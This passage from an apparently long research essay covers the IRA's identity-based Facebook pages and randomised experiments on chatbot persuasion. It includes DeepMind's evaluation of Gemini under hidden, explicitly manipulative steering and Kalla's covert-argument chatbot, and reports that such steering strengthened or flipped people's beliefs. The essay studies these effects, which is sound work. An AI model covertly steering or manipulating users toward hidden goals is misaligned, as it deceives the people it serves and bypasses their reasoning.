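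On Facebook, the staff posed as Americans running pages for people with an identity or a cause in common. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, one of two studies that outside researchers wrote for the committee, analysed 81 of these pages. Twenty of them attracted more than 99% of all likes, shares and comments. The ten most liked were:

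| Page | Intended audience | Likes (millions) | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Patriotic | Patriotic conservatives, gun owners | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Stop A.I. ("Stop All Invaders") | Opponents of illegal immigration | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Heart of Texas | Conservative Texans, supporters of secession | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Blacktivist | Black Americans | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| United Muslims of America | Muslims | 2.5 | 1.3 |
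| Army of Jesus | Conservative Christians | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Brown Power | Latinos | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| LGBT United | Gay, bisexual and transgender people | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| South United | Conservative Southerners | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| BM ("Black Matters") | Black Americans | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Veterans had a Facebook page of their own, and an Instagram account for them had more than 215,000 followers.

Howard and colleagues describe a two-step method. The agency first drew people to a page by repeating what members of the target group already said about themselves, such as that they supported veterans and the police, or were proud of their race and heritage. Its staff then posted material meant to anger the page's followers. A conservative might first like a tribute to a soldier and later read that the government treated refugees better than veterans. On Blacktivist, the staff wrote about police violence, slavery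 and mass incarceration. On United Muslims of America, they mostly presented Islam in a good light and condemned terrorist attacks, while on the conservative pages they described Muslims as terrorists.

Much of this was identity affirmation, and some of the grievances were real. It also attracted attention cheaply. The agency's advertisements for people interested in Black politics and culture cost roughly $11,000, appeared 13.6 million times and drew 1.4 million clicks.

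### Few posts about candidates

The Senate Intelligence Committee cites a count from *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the other study written for it, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues. About 6% of the agency's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts named Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. These figures include posts from after the election. Of the 1,519 advertisements that people saw before the election, 77 named either candidate. Howard and colleagues report that most posts on the conservative pages in 2015 were patriotic slogans or positive stories about the armed services, but that attacks on Muslims and on President Obama were also common.

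Posts that don't name a candidate can't all be treated as affirmation, because such a post might be a tribute to the South or an attack on immigrants, and these counts do not separate the two. The most liked and shared Facebook posts were about guns, immigration, police violence and other disputes, so angry posts may have spread further than proud ones.

The committee also warns against inferring the agency's aims from these proportions. Harmless posts made a fake persona believable and gathered followers for the occasional message that mattered. In late October 2016, for example, the Army of Jesus page carried short devotional posts. On 1 November it posted that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day the devotional posts resumed. If the committee is right, the agency used affirmation partly to prepare people for belief change.

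Before the election, the agency encouraged conservatives to support Trump. It told other groups to boycott the vote or choose a minor candidate. Five days before the election, a Blacktivist post described not voting as a way to exercise one's rights. Few of these followers had to change sides for the agency to get what it wanted, which was for some of them to vote and others to stay at home.

### Opposing crowds in Houston

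In May 2016 the agency drew two of its audiences to opposing rallies in Houston. It used Heart of Texas to advertise a protest called "Stop Islamization of Texas" outside the Islamic Da'wah Center at noon on 21 May, and United Muslims of America to advertise a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event. Both groups turned up, local news organisations covered them live, and the two sides attacked each other verbally. The agency's staff organised both events from St Petersburg and spent $200 promoting them.

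People who went to either event probably already agreed with its cause. They might have given a pollster the same views on Islam the day before and the day after, even though they spent part of that Saturday shouting at strangers.

The agency also promoted events outside Houston. Facebook identified at least 130 events that the agency had promoted, and about 62,500 users said they would attend one. Saying so took only a click, so far fewer may have gone.

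These events are better evidence of mobilisation than of affirmation. Someone who already wanted to protest may need only to learn where and when others who agree with them will meet. In the spring of 2015 the agency had tried to gather a crowd in New York by offering free hot dogs, and the response encouraged its staff to use Facebook's event listings much more. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the Houston protesters would have stayed at home without months of posts about Texan pride or the virtues of Islam.

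### Two searches for an effect

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) improved on earlier work mainly by using comparison groups. It reused a survey designed for another purpose, in which YouGov interviewed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The interviews took place in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers data identifying 4,256 of the agency's accounts, so they could see who had interacted with one. They counted liking or retweeting an agency tweet, following an agency account, and indirect contact, such as following someone who mentioned an agency account.

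About 19% of the participants had interacted with an agency account at some point. People were most likely to have done so if they mainly followed political accounts from their own side, followed politics closely and used Twitter often. To measure change, the researchers compared 44 people who first interacted with an agency account between the two interviews to 1,106 who had not.

The researchers examined six outcomes. Two were measures of political views, a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative and agreement with ten political statements. Two were measures of feelings about the opposing party, a rating from 0 to 100 and whether participants would be unhappy to work or socialise with its supporters or to have one marry into the family. The last two came from Twitter data and were the number of political accounts participants followed and the share of those accounts that belonged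 to their own side. Interacting with the agency was not significantly associated with any of the six.

A group of 44 can reveal only fairly large effects. In a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{44}+\frac{1}{1106}} \approx 0.43 .$$

If changes in the rating of the opposing party had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would have been likely to detect an effect only if the agency had moved the rating by more than 6 points. Bail and colleagues used a more elaborate model that accounted for party, age, income and other traits, and it may have been somewhat more precise. They also ran a larger test, covering February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with the agency and 1,017 who had not. By the same formula,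 this test could detect an effect of about 0.21 standard deviations. It detected no effect either, but its only outcome was a five-point scale of ideology, so it did not provide a more precise test of effects on feelings or behaviour.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election itself. YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in all, from every account these people followed, and picked out those from the agency. They counted a post as exposure if it could have appeared in someone's feed, since they could not know whether the person had read it.

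One per cent of participants, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to agency posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many agency posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant received about 4 agency posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median participant received none.

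Eady and colleagues tested whether exposure was associated with changes in people's ideology, in their positions on eight issues, including tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border, and in how far apart they thought Trump and Clinton stood on the same questions. The estimated relationships were tiny, at around 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the tests ruled out anything larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate for vote choice was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

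These limits are much tighter than those of the earlier study, but they provide little evidence about heavy exposure. Many of the people counted as exposed had hardly encountered the agency, and the 15 who received most of its posts are too few for firm conclusions. Neither team could assign exposure at random, because it would be unethical to send Russian propaganda to voters. Both compared the same people before and after, which controls for stable differences between people. This does not fully answer Bennett and Iyengar's objection about self-selection, since someone who was already growing more partisan might also have begun to follow accounts that shared the agency's posts.

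### Outcomes other than opinion

Some of these outcomes could have shown affirmation even if nobody's opinions had changed. If the agency had made Republicans more hostile to Democrats, Republicans' answers about working with Democrats or having one in the family should have changed. If it had made people more attached to their own side, they should have followed more accounts from that side.

The broadest measure of voting in Eady and colleagues comes closest to capturing what the agency wanted. It gives a score of +1 to people who preferred Clinton in April but then voted for Trump, voted for a minor candidate or did not vote. People who preferred Trump but then voted for Clinton, voted for a minor candidate or did not vote score −1, and those who voted for their original choice score 0. A Clinton supporter who followed Blacktivist's advice and stayed at home would therefore raise the average.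 A Trump supporter whom the agency persuaded to vote for him would also raise it, by scoring 0 instead of −1. The measure would miss an equal rise in turnout on both sides, but the agency was trying to raise turnout among Trump supporters and lower it among Clinton supporters. The estimated effect was close to zero and, if anything, slightly unfavourable to Trump.

These results weaken the argument that researchers found nothing because they asked only about opinions, though the same results from stronger tests would weaken it more. The results on feelings and on which accounts people followed depend on 44 people in one month, after Twitter's suspensions had cut the number of agency accounts active each day from about 300 to 100. The voting result covers more people at a more important time, but most of the exposure went to strong Republicans, many of whom would have voted for Trump anyway.

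Neither study measured attitude strength, rally attendance or donations, all of which affirmation might affect. In PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, Bail says his team also did not examine effects on public trust or on the news.

### Wrong outcomes or little influence

One explanation for the null results is that the campaign targeted people who were already convinced, so its effects would not show up as changed opinions. The agency's managers tracked comments, likes, reposts and audience size, all of which can rise without anyone changing their mind. In Houston, at least a few people acted on the agency's posts.

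There is also experimental evidence that the material provoked its audience. In *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark*, a randomised trial for the research organisation RAND, Helmus, Marrone and colleagues (2020) showed more than 1,500 Facebook users memes that Russia had used in 2016. RAND's newsletter of the same title (2020) reports that the memes produced strong partisan reactions, and that people were less inclined to like a post if they learned it came from a foreign campaign. A like shows that a post pleased someone at that moment, but it doesn't show whether they were any firmer in their views a week later.

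The other explanation is that the campaign did very little. The strong Republicans who received most of the agency's posts also read posts from American politicians and news organisations, and could easily find elsewhere anything the agency told them about immigration or Clinton. Even among the people in Bail's study who interacted with the agency's accounts, those interactions made up on average only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. American campaigns, which know their voters better, also struggle to produce measurable effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements on policy issues moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations.

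Both explanations rely on the audience already being partisan. The second is more convincing for ordinary Twitter users, because the first would require the agency to have made people more certain or more active without measurably affecting their feelings about the other party, which accounts they followed or how they voted.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so damage their trust in elections. If so, the campaign changed beliefs largely through American news coverage and debate, among people who may never have seen one of the agency's posts.

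It is still unknown whether the agency changed the opinions of its pages' loyal followers. Both studies covered only Twitter, where in 2016 most of the agency's posts reached people through retweets by someone they followed. The pages were on Facebook, and the agency's Instagram accounts drew more than twice as many likes, comments and other responses as the pages did. Neither study measured the effect of reading Blacktivist or Heart of Texas every day for a year, which gives a person much more affirmation than scrolling past a retweet.

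## Opinion-shift experiments with conversational AI

Researchers can choose at random who talks with a chatbot, which was not possible with the Americans who read Blacktivist. Experiments with chatbots have therefore produced far better evidence about belief change than any study of a real campaign. In nearly all of them, the chatbot argues for a position assigned to it by researchers, who have therefore learned a lot about the effects of argument but little about the effects of agreement.

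### Facts as the main lever

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) gives the full account of the test with 19 language models that Simon describes. The researchers ran three experiments with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many took part more than once, which produced 76,977 sets of answers. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, were among the strongest available in May 2025.

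Each participant received one of 707 political statements, on subjects from housing to national security. The experiments followed the usual opinion-shift design, except that they asked three 0–100 questions about each statement instead of one. Participants also explained their view in writing before the conversation. A model then tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen in advance, whether or not they already held it. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points.

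The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random:

| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
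| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible |

Deep canvassing, norms and moral reframing come closest to identity affirmation, because each begins from who the person is or what their group thinks. Information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. The next-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these techniques may still work for human persuaders, for instance if people find an AI less empathic. In all eight cases, the model was using the person's values or group to bring them to an assigned position, and none of the instructions was simply to tell people that they were right.

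The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. An updated version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than 10 under the others. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its true strength is very uncertain because the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Claims were also less accurate when there were more of them. The accurate share of GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62% under the information strategy. Inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, since telling one model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive.

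Post-training, the further training that a model receives after learning from a large body of text, also affected how far opinions shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict, partway through a conversation, how far the person's opinion would shift. They used its predictions to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points for the open models and 0.6 for the commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had post-trained them were 3.5 points apart. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. This way of picking replies favours those expected to move the rating. If praising the steelworker would leave his rating at 90, the method would not favour praise, even if it made him more certain.

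Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. To tailor the model's arguments, the more elaborate versions used two signs of attitude strength: how confident participants were in their view and how important the issue was to them. The researchers asked about both before the conversation. Afterwards, they asked participants for their attitude again, their reasons if it had changed, and ratings of the conversation. They did not repeat the questions about confidence and importance, so they could not check whether talking to a chatbot made supporters hold their views more firmly.

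### Contests with human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade better than AI. In their first three studies, participants exchanged text messages about one of ten British policies with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all used the information strategy. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

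The human persuaders came from three groups. The researchers ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

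| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted people's opinions and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they made about 50% more factual claims than before, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

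The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their rating of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

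The restriction changed several things at once, so the result does not prove that the number of claims was responsible. For example, slower replies give people more time to think of objections. But the result counts against the idea that the AI did better because it was unusually good at making people feel understood. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

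Another research group also found a lead over humans, using a different comparison. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, seven models outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

These shifts fade. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Even a small effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers when it lasts for months.

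### Evidence that contradicts a group's position

Chatbots have had some success even where politics is most partisan, which suggests that group loyalty does not block evidence. Likely Trump voters' loyalty to their candidate is among the strongest in America, yet a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved them 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is small compared with the shifts on individual policies, but it is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

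In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied what causes such effects, using beliefs that many psychologists consider nearly immune to evidence. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model turned each answer into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave at least 50. A chatbot then argued against each person's theory with reasons and evidence that addressed what they had said.

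In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, this standard conversation reduced average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Belief fell by a similar amount when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, when the AI wrote about half as much, and when its instructions were to inform rather than persuade. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and instead told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, that version asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

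The chatbot that only informed people showed much less warmth than the standard one but changed beliefs about as much. Across conversations, efforts to build rapport had no measurable relation to belief change. Rapport may still have helped a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more between versions.

A second experiment, with 903 people, compared the chatbot with a conversation on an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after the unrelated one. A single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the standard conversation's effect. Participants also reported how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter whose friends and family agreed most, the chatbot still reduced belief by about 7 points more than the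 unrelated conversation. The reduction was 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to how they saw the world and 14.7 among the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that people who belong to a circle of believers can still be persuaded by facts. It is weaker evidence about political identity, because most groups don't require their members to doubt the moon landings. It also shows little about affirmation, because even the chatbot without facts said that the theory was false. The experiment shows that sympathy is a poor way to contradict someone, but not what happens when a chatbot sympathises and agrees. Participants rated their confidence, so the experiment could have detected a person at 80 becoming surer, but no version of the chatbot was meant to strengthen belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless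 it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories, but with people who were uncertain to begin with.

An earlier experiment tested the effect of group membership more directly. In 2023 Hackenburg, Tappin and two other researchers had GPT-4 write political messages in the voice of a member of the reader's own party, and tested them on nearly 5,000 Americans. On average, these messages were not significantly more persuasive than messages GPT-4 wrote without that role. Participants read a single message rather than having a conversation, and the message still argued for a policy. The result suggests that a shared party label adds little to an argument, at least when an AI claims the label in a few paragraphs.

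Argyle and six colleagues (2025) used language models to deliver arguments in a consistent style. The models changed attitudes on policy, but tailoring the message or letting people interact with the AI added little to the effect of a single generic message. In the much larger levers study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Argyle and colleagues also measured how willing people were to grant their political opponents the democratic respect they would want for themselves, and found weaker and less consistent effects. A chatbot can therefore change someone's view of a policy without much changing their view of the people who oppose it, and it is possible that affirmation does the reverse.

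### Eight weeks of covert argument

Paid volunteers who have agreed to discuss politics for ten minutes are in an unusual position. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied longer use by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to one of three groups for two months. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

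| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

A single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of AI models persuading people on a large scale outside the laboratory, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat champion debaters.

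Kalla's experiment is the best available evidence on covert persuasion over time, but his persuasive chatbot always argued against the user's side. Users may seldom have discussed the economic policy with it, in which case a chatbot that agreed with them about the policy would face the same problem. Or covert argument may have had little effect even when the policy did come up. If that was because people resist or ignore contradiction, the result tells us less about agreement, which gives users no reason to change the subject. A chatbot can also confirm a grievance in conversations that are not about policy, such as a complaint about a lost job.

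*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour more than it changes how people understand politics. Its authors present this as reassuring, since most people will go on reading little political news. It would be less reassuring about the minority who already hear mostly from their own side.

### Opposite shifts and the ends of the scale

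A chatbot that agrees with everyone has no single target, and this causes trouble for an average. Suppose half the participants rate a tariff at 30 and half rate it at 70. A chatbot agrees with each of them, and they move to 22 and 78. The mean rating afterwards is

$$\bar{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}(22) + \tfrac{1}{2}(78) = 50,$$

exactly what it was before. If the control group stays at 30 and 70, the opinion-shift test gives an estimate of zero. But the average distance from neutral has risen from 20 to

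$$\bar{D} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|22 - 50| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|78 - 50| = 28 .$$

Everyone has become more extreme, and the two camps, once 40 points apart, are now 56 points apart.

Researchers can fix this without collecting new data. They can count movement as positive when it goes further in the direction a person already leaned, which gives an effect of 8 points in this example, or they can report the distance from neutral. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) takes the second approach in a test of AI-guided reflection before group discussions. Participants rated policies from 1 to 7, and the researchers also folded the scale at its midpoint, so that 1 and 7 both became 3, and 4 became 0. However, a folded scale shows no change when someone switches sides by moving from 30 to 70, because both scores are equally far from neutral. Google DeepMind's test for harmful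 manipulation avoids both problems by reporting strengthening and flipping separately.

Ratings near the ends of the scale are harder to deal with. Someone who starts at 98 can rise by only 2 points, however much a conversation affects them. If agreement would lift everyone by 10 points, but half a group start at 60 and half at 98, the measured average rise is 6. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support for their first set of ten statements so that ratings would have room to move in either direction. But support can be moderate overall even when the public is split into two camps near the ends of the scale, and affirmation might affect people in those camps most.

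Supporters move less partly because they have less room on the scale. Under the averaging rule that Coppock's results suggest, people also move less when an argument points close to where they already are. If a message points to 90 with a precision of 1, and people's prior beliefs have a precision of 4, someone at 30 moves up by 12 points, while someone at 80 moves up by only 2, even though the scale would allow 20.

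These limits are not faults in the experiments as tests of argument. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot could bring people to a given position, and for that question an average shift towards one target is a sensible measure. Several of them also broke down their results by what people thought at the start:

| Experiment | Results by starting position |
|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | An effect of 15.2 points for people who disagreed at the start, against 9.4 for everyone |
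| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | An AI lead over humans of 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th; 48% of initial opponents ended in support after talking with the AI |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | A fall in belief at every starting level from 50 upwards |
| The election experiment that AEI describes | A shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters |
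| Kalla | Covert argument against each person's existing view |

The most impressive results were among people who opposed a policy. Nearly half of them supported it after a conversation with the AI that typically lasted 14 minutes, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. This challenges the view that people simply defend what they already believe.

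The breakdowns suggest that people who did not start as opponents also moved. If two in five participants in the levers study disagreed at the start and moved by 15.2 points, the other three in five must have moved by about 5.5 points for the overall average to be 9.4. Some of them were neutral, but others already agreed and presumably came to agree more strongly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's smaller lead among people who already agreed may partly reflect how little room they had left to move. The chatbot argued for these people's side with dozens of factual claims, so any strengthening of their views could have come from the facts, the agreement or both.

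*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer to a direct test. In this randomised experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 was instructed to strengthen each participant's stated view on a current political issue, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. It could weaken people's attitudes but not strengthen them. This is the clearest evidence so far that a conversation with an agreeable chatbot may leave the steelworker's views largely unchanged, perhaps because he has already heard the arguments. However, strengthening a view is not quite the same as affirming a person. A model could follow the instruction by giving him five more reasons for the tariff, without ever telling him that politicians had sold out people like him.

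## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a test that separately counts people who change sides and people who move further in the direction they already leaned. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model from late 2025. On public policy, people who started neutral or on the model's side strengthened their views more often after talking with it than after reading arguments for that side. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4 experiment, in which a chatbot could weaken attitudes but not strengthen them.

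Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. On this view, an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, and if it succeeds, it may also lead them to make a choice that is bad for them. The researchers therefore measured both propensity (how often the model used manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed). Efficacy includes changes caused by good arguments, because the researchers could not separate these from the effects of manipulation.

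### Design of the nine studies

The test consisted of nine studies with 10,101 participants in total. The UK, the US and India each had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. In the public policy studies, each participant received one of three national issues. In the US, these were federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and live facial recognition by the police. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

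Each study began like an ordinary opinion-shift test, with a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. With explicit steering, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative techniques. With non-explicit steering, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make up facts. Conversations in both conditions lasted at least five exchanges. The control group had no chatbot and turned over information cards on a screen.

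The cards were also one-sided. An American in the control group might read six arguments for ending federal funding of public broadcasters and none for keeping it. The comparison therefore shows how much more a chatbot influences people than the cards do, but not how much either influences people compared with nothing. If hearing their own side is enough to make people more extreme, the cards would have done this to some extent too.

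### Strengthening and flipping

A participant can count towards only one of the two measures of belief change. People who start on the model's side, or at exactly 50, can only count as strengthened, and those who start on the other side can only count as flipped.

Strengthening requires a minimum movement, which Akbulut and colleagues give in an appendix. A person must cover at least half the distance between their first rating and the end of the scale. If $x$ is the first rating and $y$ the last, the person counts as strengthened when

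$$y \ge \frac{x+100}{2} \;\text{ if the model argues in favour,} \qquad y \le \frac{x}{2} \;\text{ if it argues against.}$$

Suppose the steelworker, who rates the tariff at 90, talks with a model that argues for it. He counts as strengthened if he finishes at 95 or above, and as unchanged if he finishes at 94. The shopkeeper starts at 35 and counts as flipped if the same model brings her to 55, past the midpoint. A flip has no minimum size, so a move from 49 to 51 counts, even though the much larger move from 2 to 49 does not.

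A relative minimum partly solves the problem of people near the ends of the scale, since someone at 98 needs to gain only one point. But people can easily move a slider one point by accident. Such accidents should be equally common in all three conditions, so they would not create a false effect, though they could obscure a real one. The minimum is demanding in the middle of the scale. If a chatbot agreed with everyone and moved people from 30 to 22 and from 70 to 78, this rule would not count anyone's belief as strengthened.

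The measures also miss people who react against the model. If the model argued against the tariff and the steelworker went from 90 to 100 out of annoyance, he would count as not flipped, just like someone who had not moved. People who start at exactly 50 are a different problem because they have no leaning to strengthen. In Gerald Miller's terms, a model that moves them to 80 has shaped a response rather than reinforced one.

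### Results by subject

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the public policy studies, 371 of the people who could count as strengthened did so after explicit steering and 289 did not. In the control group, the figures were 312 and 354. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{371/289}{312/354} \approx \frac{1.28}{0.88} \approx 1.46 .$$

A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot did no better than the cards. The full results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

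| Outcome | Subject | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Public policy | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Strengthened belief | Finance | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Strengthened belief | Health | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Flipped belief | Public policy | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Flipped belief | Finance | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
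| Flipped belief | Health | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Agreed to an action | Public policy | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Agreed to an action | Finance | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Agreed to an action | Health | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Committed money | Public policy | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Committed money | Finance | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
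| Committed money | Health | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The action was signing a petition in the policy studies and asking to speak to an adviser in the finance and health studies. In the finance studies, participants committed money by staking a bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

Judging by these ratios, Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the research, also describes it as least effective on health. The underlying percentages are less clear-cut:

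| Percentage of eligible participants | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, public policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Strengthened, finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Strengthened, health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Flipped, public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Flipped, finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Flipped, health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of participants on health than on finance. The odds ratio for strengthening is much higher in finance mainly because the finance cards strengthened so few people's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues accept that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. The health cards looked like focus group reviews, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable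 and more repetitive than the others, possibly because Gemini's built-in safeguards made it cautious about medical topics.

The policy results on strengthening are the most relevant to identity affirmation. Nearly half of the eligible people who only read cards moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and talking with Gemini raised that share by 8 or 9 percentage points. This is good evidence that a chatbot can make some people more extreme in a view they already hold, although the eligible group includes an unknown number who started at 50. The results may differ from those of the GPT-4 experiment because of the newer model, the different measure or the control group used.

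### Petitions and donations matched to final beliefs

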